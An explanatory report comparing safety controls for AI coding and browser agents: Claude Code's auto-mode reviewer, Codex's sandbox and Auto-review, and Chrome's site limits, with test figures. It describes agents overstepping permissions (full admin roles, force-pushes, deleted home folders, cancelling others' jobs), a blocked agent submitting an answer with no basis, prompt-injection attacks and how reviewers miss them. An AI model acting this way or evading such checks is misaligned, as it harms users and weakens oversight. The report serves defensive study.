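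The reviewer also checks whether a permission is broader than the request requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and the reviewer blocked it. Here a model enforced the principle of least privilege after the agent passed over a narrower permission that was available.

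Anthropic supplies default rules to guide these judgements. In March there were more than 20, covering destructive actions, data leaks, weakened security, use of things the agent has no reason to trust, and changes that skip review or affect other people. The list has grown since. Some current rules separate credentials that belong to the task from those that don't. For example, Claude may read the project's own secrets file and send a credential to the service it is for, but the reviewer should stop Claude from writing a live credential to a file or using credentials that belong to the host machine.

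Anthropic's configuration guide describes two kinds of blocking rule. One is a soft deny, which the user can override by describing the exact action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. The approval normally covers that one action and not later repeats of it.

A hard deny applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

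Anthropic writes hard deny rules in ordinary prose and the reviewer interprets them, so they aren't a hard boundary despite the name. The rule against exfiltration, for example, works only if the reviewer classifies an action as exfiltration. The hard boundary in this system is a deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings. Ordinary code applies that rule before the reviewer is involved, and neither the user's wording nor the model's judgment affects it.

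Users can also state limits in conversation. If someone types "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message that set the limit when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

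By default, the reviewer applies the same rules to every user. It does not learn what a particular user would accept, though some researchers are trying to make this possible.

### Reading files without review

Most of these checks concern what the agent does, and reading is largely exempt. Claude can open any file in the project without asking the reviewer. The first time it uses its file tools to read something outside the project, Claude Code currently asks the user, who can:

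- allow this read and all later ones
- allow this read only, and get another prompt next time
- refuse this read only, and get another prompt next time
- refuse, and block such reads from now on.

The first option gives Claude standing access to files, much like Full Disk Access on a Mac, although the operating system's own limits still apply. Claude then decides which files a task requires. The last option sets a hard limit on Claude's file tools that applies in every mode and remains in later sessions.

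Auto mode therefore protects private data mostly when an action might send it elsewhere. If the tenant used an agent like this for the rental application, the agent could open the hospital letter while looking for a payslip, but the reviewer would examine the step that sent a document to the landlord. This makes sense for programming, which involves reading hundreds of harmless files. It suits a folder of personal documents less well, because someone may object to an agent reading a letter even if it never sends it.

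### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions the reviewer blocked, and the false negative rate is the share of actions it should have blocked but let through.

| Test set | Measure | After the quick answer | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
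| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by reducing the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 of the 10,000 calls to about 40. But it also reverses some correct blocks, which raises the share of overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

That 17% is only about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a model to detect too.

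In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which suggests some tidying but doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the reviewer treated that as approval for the new action.

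In these mistakes, the user had agreed to something, but the reviewer didn't check whether that agreement covered the damage this particular action could do. The tenant's request to "finish my application" has the same problem, because it clearly covers attaching a payslip but probably doesn't cover logging in to an employer's payroll site. Anthropic tried to fix the reviewer's mistakes by rewriting its instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

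Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for people who had been reading every prompt carefully. Its overall value therefore depends a good deal on how many people read the prompts.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most prompts concern harmless commands. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently exercise judgement when asked about the work as a whole, and much less when asked about one shell command out of dozens.

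Many users also set Claude Code to show fewer prompts. By August, 62% had at some point skipped all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise by watching for trouble, which is reasonable with one agent but harder with several running at once.

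*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of people who work with software, found that participants gave up on reviewing the information in prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much detail. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since people may approve only to get on with their work. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore learn a permission that the user never considered.

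### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

For a more direct comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts.

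The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
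| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a person's approval for every command, in addition to auto mode's, would have added very little protection. The two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (about 5%) than of those it caught (14.6%). If they had blocked the same share of both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of six. Presumably, many of the commands the model failed to flag didn't look dangerous to people either.

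Fatigue accounts for part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But most testers approved the dangerous command even before they had much time to get tired.

One likely reason is that they had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment on somebody else's code. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably read more carefully. The study also planted only one command per person, so it can't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. 13.6% is therefore probably too low for experienced developers working on their own projects, though the approval rates and the number of people who skip checks altogether suggest that their true rate isn't very high.

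The planted commands may also have been easier for auto mode to catch than real mistakes. They were clearly dangerous, and since the vendor inserted them, the user's request presumably gave no reason to run them. The overeager actions in the March test grew out of what the user wanted, which made consent hard to judge. The tester study also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked acceptable commands in the same sessions. The catch rate is hard to interpret without that figure, because a reviewer can raise its catch rate by blocking more of everything.

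Still, the gap is large. Even if experienced developers blocked four times as many of the commands as these testers did, they would block just over half.

### Real sessions and hired attackers

In August, Anthropic published three more comparisons, which cover risks that the tester study didn't. Each comparison has limits, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its default is safe.

One drew on real use in May and June. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to data use, and had a model grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic had told them to review high-stakes work by hand. Anyone who followed that advice would have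 made the manual sessions riskier to begin with, so the difference can't all be credited to the reviewer.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Apollo had shared, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence that the changes work more generally.

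Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The same models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
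| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with its automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The zero reflects the Claude models more than auto mode. With the checks off, injections succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720, so the reviewer and the injection screen had almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer can help against injection, since the rate there fell by more than two thirds.

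Neither result shows what would happen against an attacker who keeps adjusting. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the comparison. In a different test, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The comparison also left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

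### AmPermBench: when the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent test, found much worse results. It studied requests where the user's goal is clear but its exact extent isn't. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks of four kinds: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and clearing out stored files. All the tasks involve a cooperative user and no attacker.

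In one task, the user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". Several jobs have similar names, and some belong to other people. The researchers decided in advance which jobs the request covered, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. The wording of requests ranged from an explicit command to a remark that the job "could use attention". The tasks varied in how many items matched and how serious a mistake would be.

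Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in auto mode, in isolated containers with imitation tools, and took 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether each action was within the user's authorization. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer allowed | 47 | 64 |
| Reviewer blocked | 22 | 27 |
| Edits in the project folder, never reviewed | 42 | 51 |

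Of the 142 unauthorized actions, 115 went ahead, a false negative rate of 81%. This is partly because edits inside the project folder need no review. The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored files in that folder, so the agent could change them with an ordinary edit, and 93 of the 253 actions did so. This arrangement is unusual for a programming project, but less so for teams that manage their infrastructure through files.

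Excluding those edits, the reviewer still missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it examined, or 70.3%. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorized actions and 32% of the authorized ones, so its decisions barely distinguished the two on these tasks. The rate for authorized actions is somewhat inflated because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command in smaller pieces, and each refusal counted again.

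Auto mode had a small practical benefit. Claude completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely with permission checks off and 32.8% with auto mode on, a difference of about four tasks. All of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the reviewer stopped some unauthorized restarts of live systems. Results didn't change for tasks involving branches and jobs, and got slightly worse for those involving stored files.

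The reviewer also missed a larger share of unauthorized actions in tasks that named a single target (94.4%) than in those with the widest selection (77.6%), though the mix of tasks explains some of this gap. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer responds to signs of danger, such as a command that affects many items, and doesn't check whether the user meant to include each item.

The reviewer often can't check who owns a job, because that information appears in the output of the command that lists the jobs. Claude Code hides that output from the reviewer to help protect it against prompt injection, which also makes honest mistakes about ownership harder to catch. Claude could resolve much of the ambiguity by asking the user which job they meant, but auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

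### Why the miss rates range from 6% to 81%

These tests all measure how often the same product lets through something it should block, but they define "should block" differently.

| Test | What the reviewer should have blocked | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Synthetic attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after the repairs | Synthetic attacks inserted into coding sessions | 7% |
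| Tester study, August | Clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions that somebody noticed | 17% |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | Any change to an item the request didn't cover | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | The same, including edits that skip review | 81% |

The rates are lowest where the command itself looks dangerous. They rise when the reviewer has to work out what the user agreed to, and are highest when the answer depends on facts the reviewer can't see. The tests used different versions of auto mode, so small differences between rows mean little. But the overall pattern agrees with Anthropic's finding that most misses concern how much the user had agreed to.

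Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They designed their tasks to put authorized and unauthorized items side by side, while the 17% comes from mistakes that happened in ordinary work. Neither number is the rate that a particular user should expect. Someone who gives specific instructions in their own project is probably closer to Anthropic's figures, but a user who types "clear out the old jobs" on a cluster shared with 40 colleagues should give AmPermBench more weight.

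Anthropic has changed auto mode since April. The reviewer now runs on a newer model by default, Claude Sonnet 5, and receives information from Claude Code about whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. Under newer rules, it should block commands on a shared cluster that affect more than what the user named. These changes address some of AmPermBench's tasks fairly directly, but the reviewer still doesn't receive most results, so measuring how much the changes help would require running the benchmark again.

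How often auto mode blocks actions is also an imperfect measure of its success in everyday use. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a refusal by auto mode, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The reviewer may be useful, but at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of about 26 calls, all harmless, would still have a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Someone would have to check the refusals to know how many were correct.

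### From research preview to default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the normal way of using Claude Code in less than five months:

- In March 2026, Anthropic released it as a research preview for Team plans. Administrators had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments, and warned that it might let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous.
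- In the first week of June, it became available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) records.
- On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider.
- In the following months, it became the default on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation.
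- On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Users who have chosen a different default keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once about switching. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law start in Manual mode unless they choose otherwise.

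The change of default matters because many people never change their settings. A developer who turned on auto mode in April chose to let a model approve actions, while one who installed Claude Code in November got auto mode by default, after seeing a notice. The new default is probably an improvement for people who would otherwise have clicked through every prompt, but the minority who would have read the prompts carefully now have to find the setting to turn auto mode off.

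### What to keep for human review

Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Its documentation says auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

Some customers in Vorwerck's article follow a similar rule. When a session touches live infrastructure, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, without relying on the reviewer model.

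This advice doesn't necessarily conflict with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers were answering a stream of prompts about code they didn't care about, while Kunsman deliberately switches modes for a few sessions and knows what is at stake. Kunsman also has information that the reviewer lacks, including which systems are live and who depends on them. The reviewer lacked the same facts in AmPermBench.

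Users can get a similar effect without leaving auto mode by adding an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code prompt them before a chosen command. Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the reviewer, so the user's answer apparently replaces the reviewer's decision. In the tester study, adding a person's check to auto mode would have stopped six more commands, while replacing auto mode with a person's check would have let through 794 more. An ask rule is therefore worth adding only for commands that are rare and serious enough that the user will read the prompt, such as deleting a production database.

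## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox with a reviewer at its edge

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. A command that stays within the sandbox's limits needs no approval. A person or a reviewer model gets involved only when the agent asks to exceed those limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a reviewer model examines most of the commands the agent wants to run.

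### What Codex can do without asking

OpenAI's *Agent approvals &amp; security* describes the standard setup for a project under version control. Without asking, the agent can:

- read almost any file that the user can read
- create and change files in the workspace (the folder where the user started Codex), in temporary folders, and in any other folders the user has named
- run local commands, such as a project's tests.

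Commands have no network access. To edit a file elsewhere or download something, the agent has to request approval, by default from the user. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, presumably because a bad edit there would be harder to undo.

Some folders, such as .git, stay read-only even inside the workspace. The .git folder holds the project's history and can hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If the agent could write a hook, the user's next Git command might run it outside the sandbox.

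### How the operating system enforces the limits

On macOS and Linux, Codex uses existing sandboxing tools. The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so the agent can't escape them by having one script launch another.

Windows had no suitable sandboxing tool, so OpenAI built its own. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that blocked the network by changing settings that programs consult before they connect. Git and package installers followed these settings, but any program could ignore them and connect directly. The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account, whether or not a program follows the settings.

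With a separate account, the sandboxed commands could not read many files they needed, because Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's personal folder. OpenAI's setup program therefore gives the account permission to read the user's folder. Codex has the kind of separate account that Microsoft plans for agents in general, but this permission removes much of the privacy the account could provide.

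### Secrets that stay readable

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that the agent may be able to read configuration files containing API keys. OpenAI allows this because compilers and other development tools depend on libraries and settings scattered across the computer, and many ordinary tasks would fail if commands could read only the workspace.

Blocking the network reduces the danger because a command that reads a key can't upload it. But the model runs on OpenAI's servers, so anything the agent reads into its conversation still leaves the computer. The agent can also use a secret later, in a command that someone approves.

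At PocketOS, these defaults would probably have let the agent find the token if the file was on the same computer. But the agent could not have used it immediately, because the request to Railway needed network access, and Crane or a reviewer would first have had a chance to refuse.

An agent's actions inside the sandbox can also cause harm outside it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a code-formatting package in the project folder. Git often ignores that part of the folder, so the user may not see the change. If the user's editor runs the package whenever they save a file, the altered code runs outside the sandbox.

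Users can narrow what Codex reads. OpenAI lets them make chosen files or patterns of files unreadable while the agent keeps its ability to edit the workspace. This only protects secrets that somebody remembered to list. Some other sandboxes start with tighter limits:

- GitLab blocks reads of the folder that usually holds a user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. But if GitLab's sandbox can't start, the agent's job runs without it unless an administrator has chosen to make such jobs fail.
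- Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents prototypes in which the commands of Codex and other agents see only the folders and internet hosts that the user allows. A token in an unrelated folder would be invisible to those commands.
- AWS's sandbox gives the agent a placeholder instead of a real API key, as Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains. A gateway inserts the real key as the request leaves. An administrator can also block web requests after the agent has read from a folder of customer data.

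The AWS rule is useful because reading a file and making a web request may each be harmless on their own. However, the rule can't account for files the user has granted to the agent directly, because reads of those files bypass the software that checks the rules.

Codex's sandbox works on the user's existing files and tools, whereas many stricter designs move the work into a separate environment. OpenAI argues that reproducing a developer's setup there can take considerable work. That is a reasonable argument for letting Codex use the development tools already on a laptop, but not for giving a task that needs one project access to unrelated files such as tax returns.

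### Who decides at the edge

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, an optional mode in which a second Codex agent answers most of the requests that would otherwise go to the user. This is the automatic reviewer in Michael and Roesner's study. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains what happens when the main agent wants to leave the sandbox:

1. The agent submits the exact action for approval, such as a command that needs the network or an edit outside the permitted folders.
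2. The reviewer receives a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.
3. The reviewer judges how risky the action is and whether the user authorized it. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorization from the user, and the policy forbids critical-risk actions.
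4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative or ask the user, without pursuing the same result by another route.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer examines the retry too and can refuse again.

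Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox, but an approved command can run outside it, so the reviewer's mistakes can have serious consequences. The operating system reliably stops the agent from crossing the boundary without approval, but approval depends on the reviewer's judgment, which is a soft boundary.

Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it could check whether a computing job belongs to the user. But those results can also include text that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. Like Anthropic, OpenAI withholds the main agent's private reasoning from the reviewer.

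### From 720 interruptions to three

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the arrangement with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review | 9,280 |
| Asked to leave the sandbox and went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Of those, approved | 713 |
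| Of those, denied | 7 |

After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue on its own. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, so Auto-review removed more than 99% of the interruptions. OpenAI says interruptions fell by a factor of roughly 200 across its internal use.

Because of the sandbox, about 93% of the actions needed no decision from anyone. This lets the user leave the agent running and avoids reviews of harmless commands. OpenAI warns that the proportions depend on the task and configuration. For example, a project that constantly downloads packages would generate many more requests.

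These numbers measure convenience, not whether the 713 approvals were correct. OpenAI also compared the reviewer with employees' decisions in March 2026, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests employees had approved. But people approve some things they shouldn't, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse a few of the remaining 0.9%.

### How often the reviewer catches a bad action

To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. At the time, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning.

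| Test | Share denied |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |

The 99.3% figure covers only selected kinds of attack. Across all categories, the reviewer caught 90.2%. OpenAI says that most of the misses involved actions the reviewer rated too minor to block, and that its researchers often agreed with those ratings. Even so, 90.2% is the better figure for injection attacks in general.

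In the example of 10,000 actions, if all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught overeager actions at its rate of about 90%, it probably let through about one more bad action among the 713. This estimate is rough because real overeager actions may be harder to recognise than artificial ones.

OpenAI states that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Some of Trajectory Labs' injection attacks also succeeded with the reviewer on.

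OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. The company recommends separate monitoring for this risk, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

Still, the alternative to the reviewer is often a person tired of answering prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

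### How friction weakens the boundary

Trębacz and colleagues argue that too many approval requests make users less safe, and they describe three ways this happens.

Some users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the approvals. Others keep the sandbox but write rules that exempt too much. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Python runs whatever program it is given, so this exempts almost anything the agent might do. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex with no sandbox or approvals. Some people leave the settings alone but approve commands without understanding them, because of fatigue or lack of expertise.

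According to Wiesen, before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or turn on Full Access.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying this happened most often in Full Access mode without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real personal folder by mistake.

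The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of only a handful of such deletions and called them extremely rare. OpenAI promised extra safeguards and changed its documentation to steer people towards safer modes. The standard sandbox would probably have prevented most of the damage, because it blocks commands from changing files outside the permitted folders, whether or not the model has confused one folder with another.

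OpenAI (2026) describes the stricter setup it uses for its own staff. Administrators have removed Full Access from the available modes, and employees can't override this. Codex can reach approved internet addresses freely, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't reach some others. Administrators also exempt specific harmless commands from approval, such as one for viewing proposed code changes. This combination is sensible because it gives employees less reason to turn off the sandbox, as well as less opportunity. People who use Codex on their own computers have no administrator to set this up.

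### What Boundary-Bench measured

A hard boundary can make an agent worse at its job even when there are no approval prompts. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds security restrictions to an existing set of tests.

In August 2026 they reported results for 12 pairs, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Codex ran the three OpenAI models. Each pair attempted 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or repairing a code repository, three times under each of three policies:

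- **Unrestricted.** The agent had administrator rights, full internet access and permission to change any file.
- **Ordinary user.** The agent lost its administrator rights and kept the rest.
- **Strictest.** The agent could reach only 205 approved internet domains, could write only in a few folders, and had no way to regain administrator rights.

Linux enforced the restrictions. Nobody told the agents about them, so an agent found out only when a command failed with an ordinary error message. Even the strictest policy let agents read files anywhere, so it left secrets as exposed as Codex's standard sandbox does.

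Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3% across all 12 pairs. The table shows the three Codex pairs and the two pairs that set the remaining extremes of these ranges. The costs are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model and software | Success, unrestricted | Success, ordinary user | Success, strictest | Cost, unrestricted | Cost, strictest |
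|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $24.60 | $30.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |

Grok 4.5's success fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, but its success fell almost as much as Claude Sonnet 5's. A team that chose an agent by its unrestricted score could therefore find that it costs more or does worse work than expected.

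Some of the lost success was unavoidable because the strictest policy ruled out seven of the 89 tasks. Six required changes to protected system folders, and one needed a file from a website that wasn't on the approved list. The researchers showed that the other 82 could be solved under the policy, writing new solutions themselves for 32 of them. On those 82 tasks, the average success rate still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

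Most of that fall came from the loss of administrator rights, which alone reduced success to 66.9%. The much stricter third policy lowered it by only another 1.8 points. An agent like Codex running on a laptop is normally an ordinary user already, so the file and network limits may reduce its success by much less than the overall fall. Four of the 12 pairs scored slightly higher under the strictest policy than as an ordinary user, though differences that small could be due to chance.

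Boundary-Bench also gave agents no way to request an exception. In Codex, an agent that needs a blocked download can request it, and the reviewer will usually approve it. But Codex's standard sandbox starts with no network access, so an agent has to request downloads that Boundary-Bench allowed. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions hindered agents, not how many attacks or accidents they would prevent.

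### What agents do when something is blocked

On the solvable tasks, the agents rarely gave up, and the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and runs that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. With Codex, almost all of the additional failures were wrong solutions, which are awkward for a user because the agent appears to have finished.

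To find out what raised the cost, the researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times per task under the unrestricted policy and 100 under the strictest, and read all 200 restricted runs. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks under the strictest policy. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building a set of programming tools from source code because the normal installation was blocked. The workarounds succeeded on one task, where the success rate stayed at 84%. On the other, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

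Across the benchmark, about a third of the restricted runs with complete records hit at least one block. Runs that hit the network limit had 10.5 refusals on average, often repeatedly from the same address. Some of these refusals probably came from installation programs retrying automatically rather than from choices by the agent.

A blocked agent can also produce an answer it has no basis for. One of the seven impossible tasks required a count from a dataset that the agent couldn't download. In at least one run, the agent submitted the right number with no sign of having obtained the data, perhaps because the model had seen the answer in training. The automatic check accepted it. A user with a new question would be more likely to get a wrong number.

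The agent's repeated attempts didn't breach the boundary, because retrying can't give an ordinary account administrator rights. But the user may see only a late result, a larger bill or a wrong answer. If the same task works with the sandbox off, the user has a strong reason to leave it off. Boundary-Bench didn't study users, but OpenAI found overly broad rules among its own staff, which suggests that people do loosen restrictions that get in their way.

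Better error messages might prevent some of the waste. In Boundary-Bench, a blocked web request returned only a standard error code, which gave the agent little reason to stop trying. AWS's sandbox names the rule that blocked a request, and Codex's reviewer explains its refusals.

The losses were also concentrated in tasks that can be identified in advance. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's original solution still worked under the strictest policy, agents did about as well as they did without restrictions. On the 32 that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times its unrestricted level. A company could therefore run its usual build and test commands in the sandbox to see which ones fail before giving the work to an agent.

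It could then make narrow exceptions for those commands. OpenAI recommends adding a folder that the agent needs to write to, or allowing a specific command such as "cargo test", which runs a Rust program's tests. An exception for all of Python would also stop the interruptions but would remove most of the protection.

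## Chrome: limits on which sites an agent may read and act on

Codex's sandbox can block the network by default, but a browser agent needs the network for almost everything it does. Google instead limits Chrome's agent to reading and acting on sites that its task involves. Google published the design in December 2025 and launched the agent, called auto browse, the following month.

### How an agent carries data between sites

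The same-origin policy applies to scripts, so it doesn't stop a person from copying text from one tab and pasting it into another. A person who does this presumably means to, but an agent might do it by mistake or because it followed instructions on the second page.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measured how often planted text could make an agent copy private data from one site to another. The researchers gave agents an ordinary task on a page with private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account. The agents then got another task on a page where an attacker had planted text, such as a Reddit thread or a Google Form. In about two thirds of 150 runs, ChatGPT Atlas wrote the exact data the attacker wanted onto the second page. The study used mostly imitation websites and did not include Chrome.

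Data also leaked without an attacker. Web pages often display part of another site inside a frame, and the same-origin policy stops the two sites from reading each other's data. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise such a page and write the summary in a text box on that page. It copied the framed site's data into the box every time.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a security company's analysis from January 2026, reports successful attacks on several agentic browsers. It doesn't name them, because the makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. The analysis describes four risky ways for data to move:

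- Text from an untrusted source enters the agent's conversation.
- Private data from a website enters the conversation.
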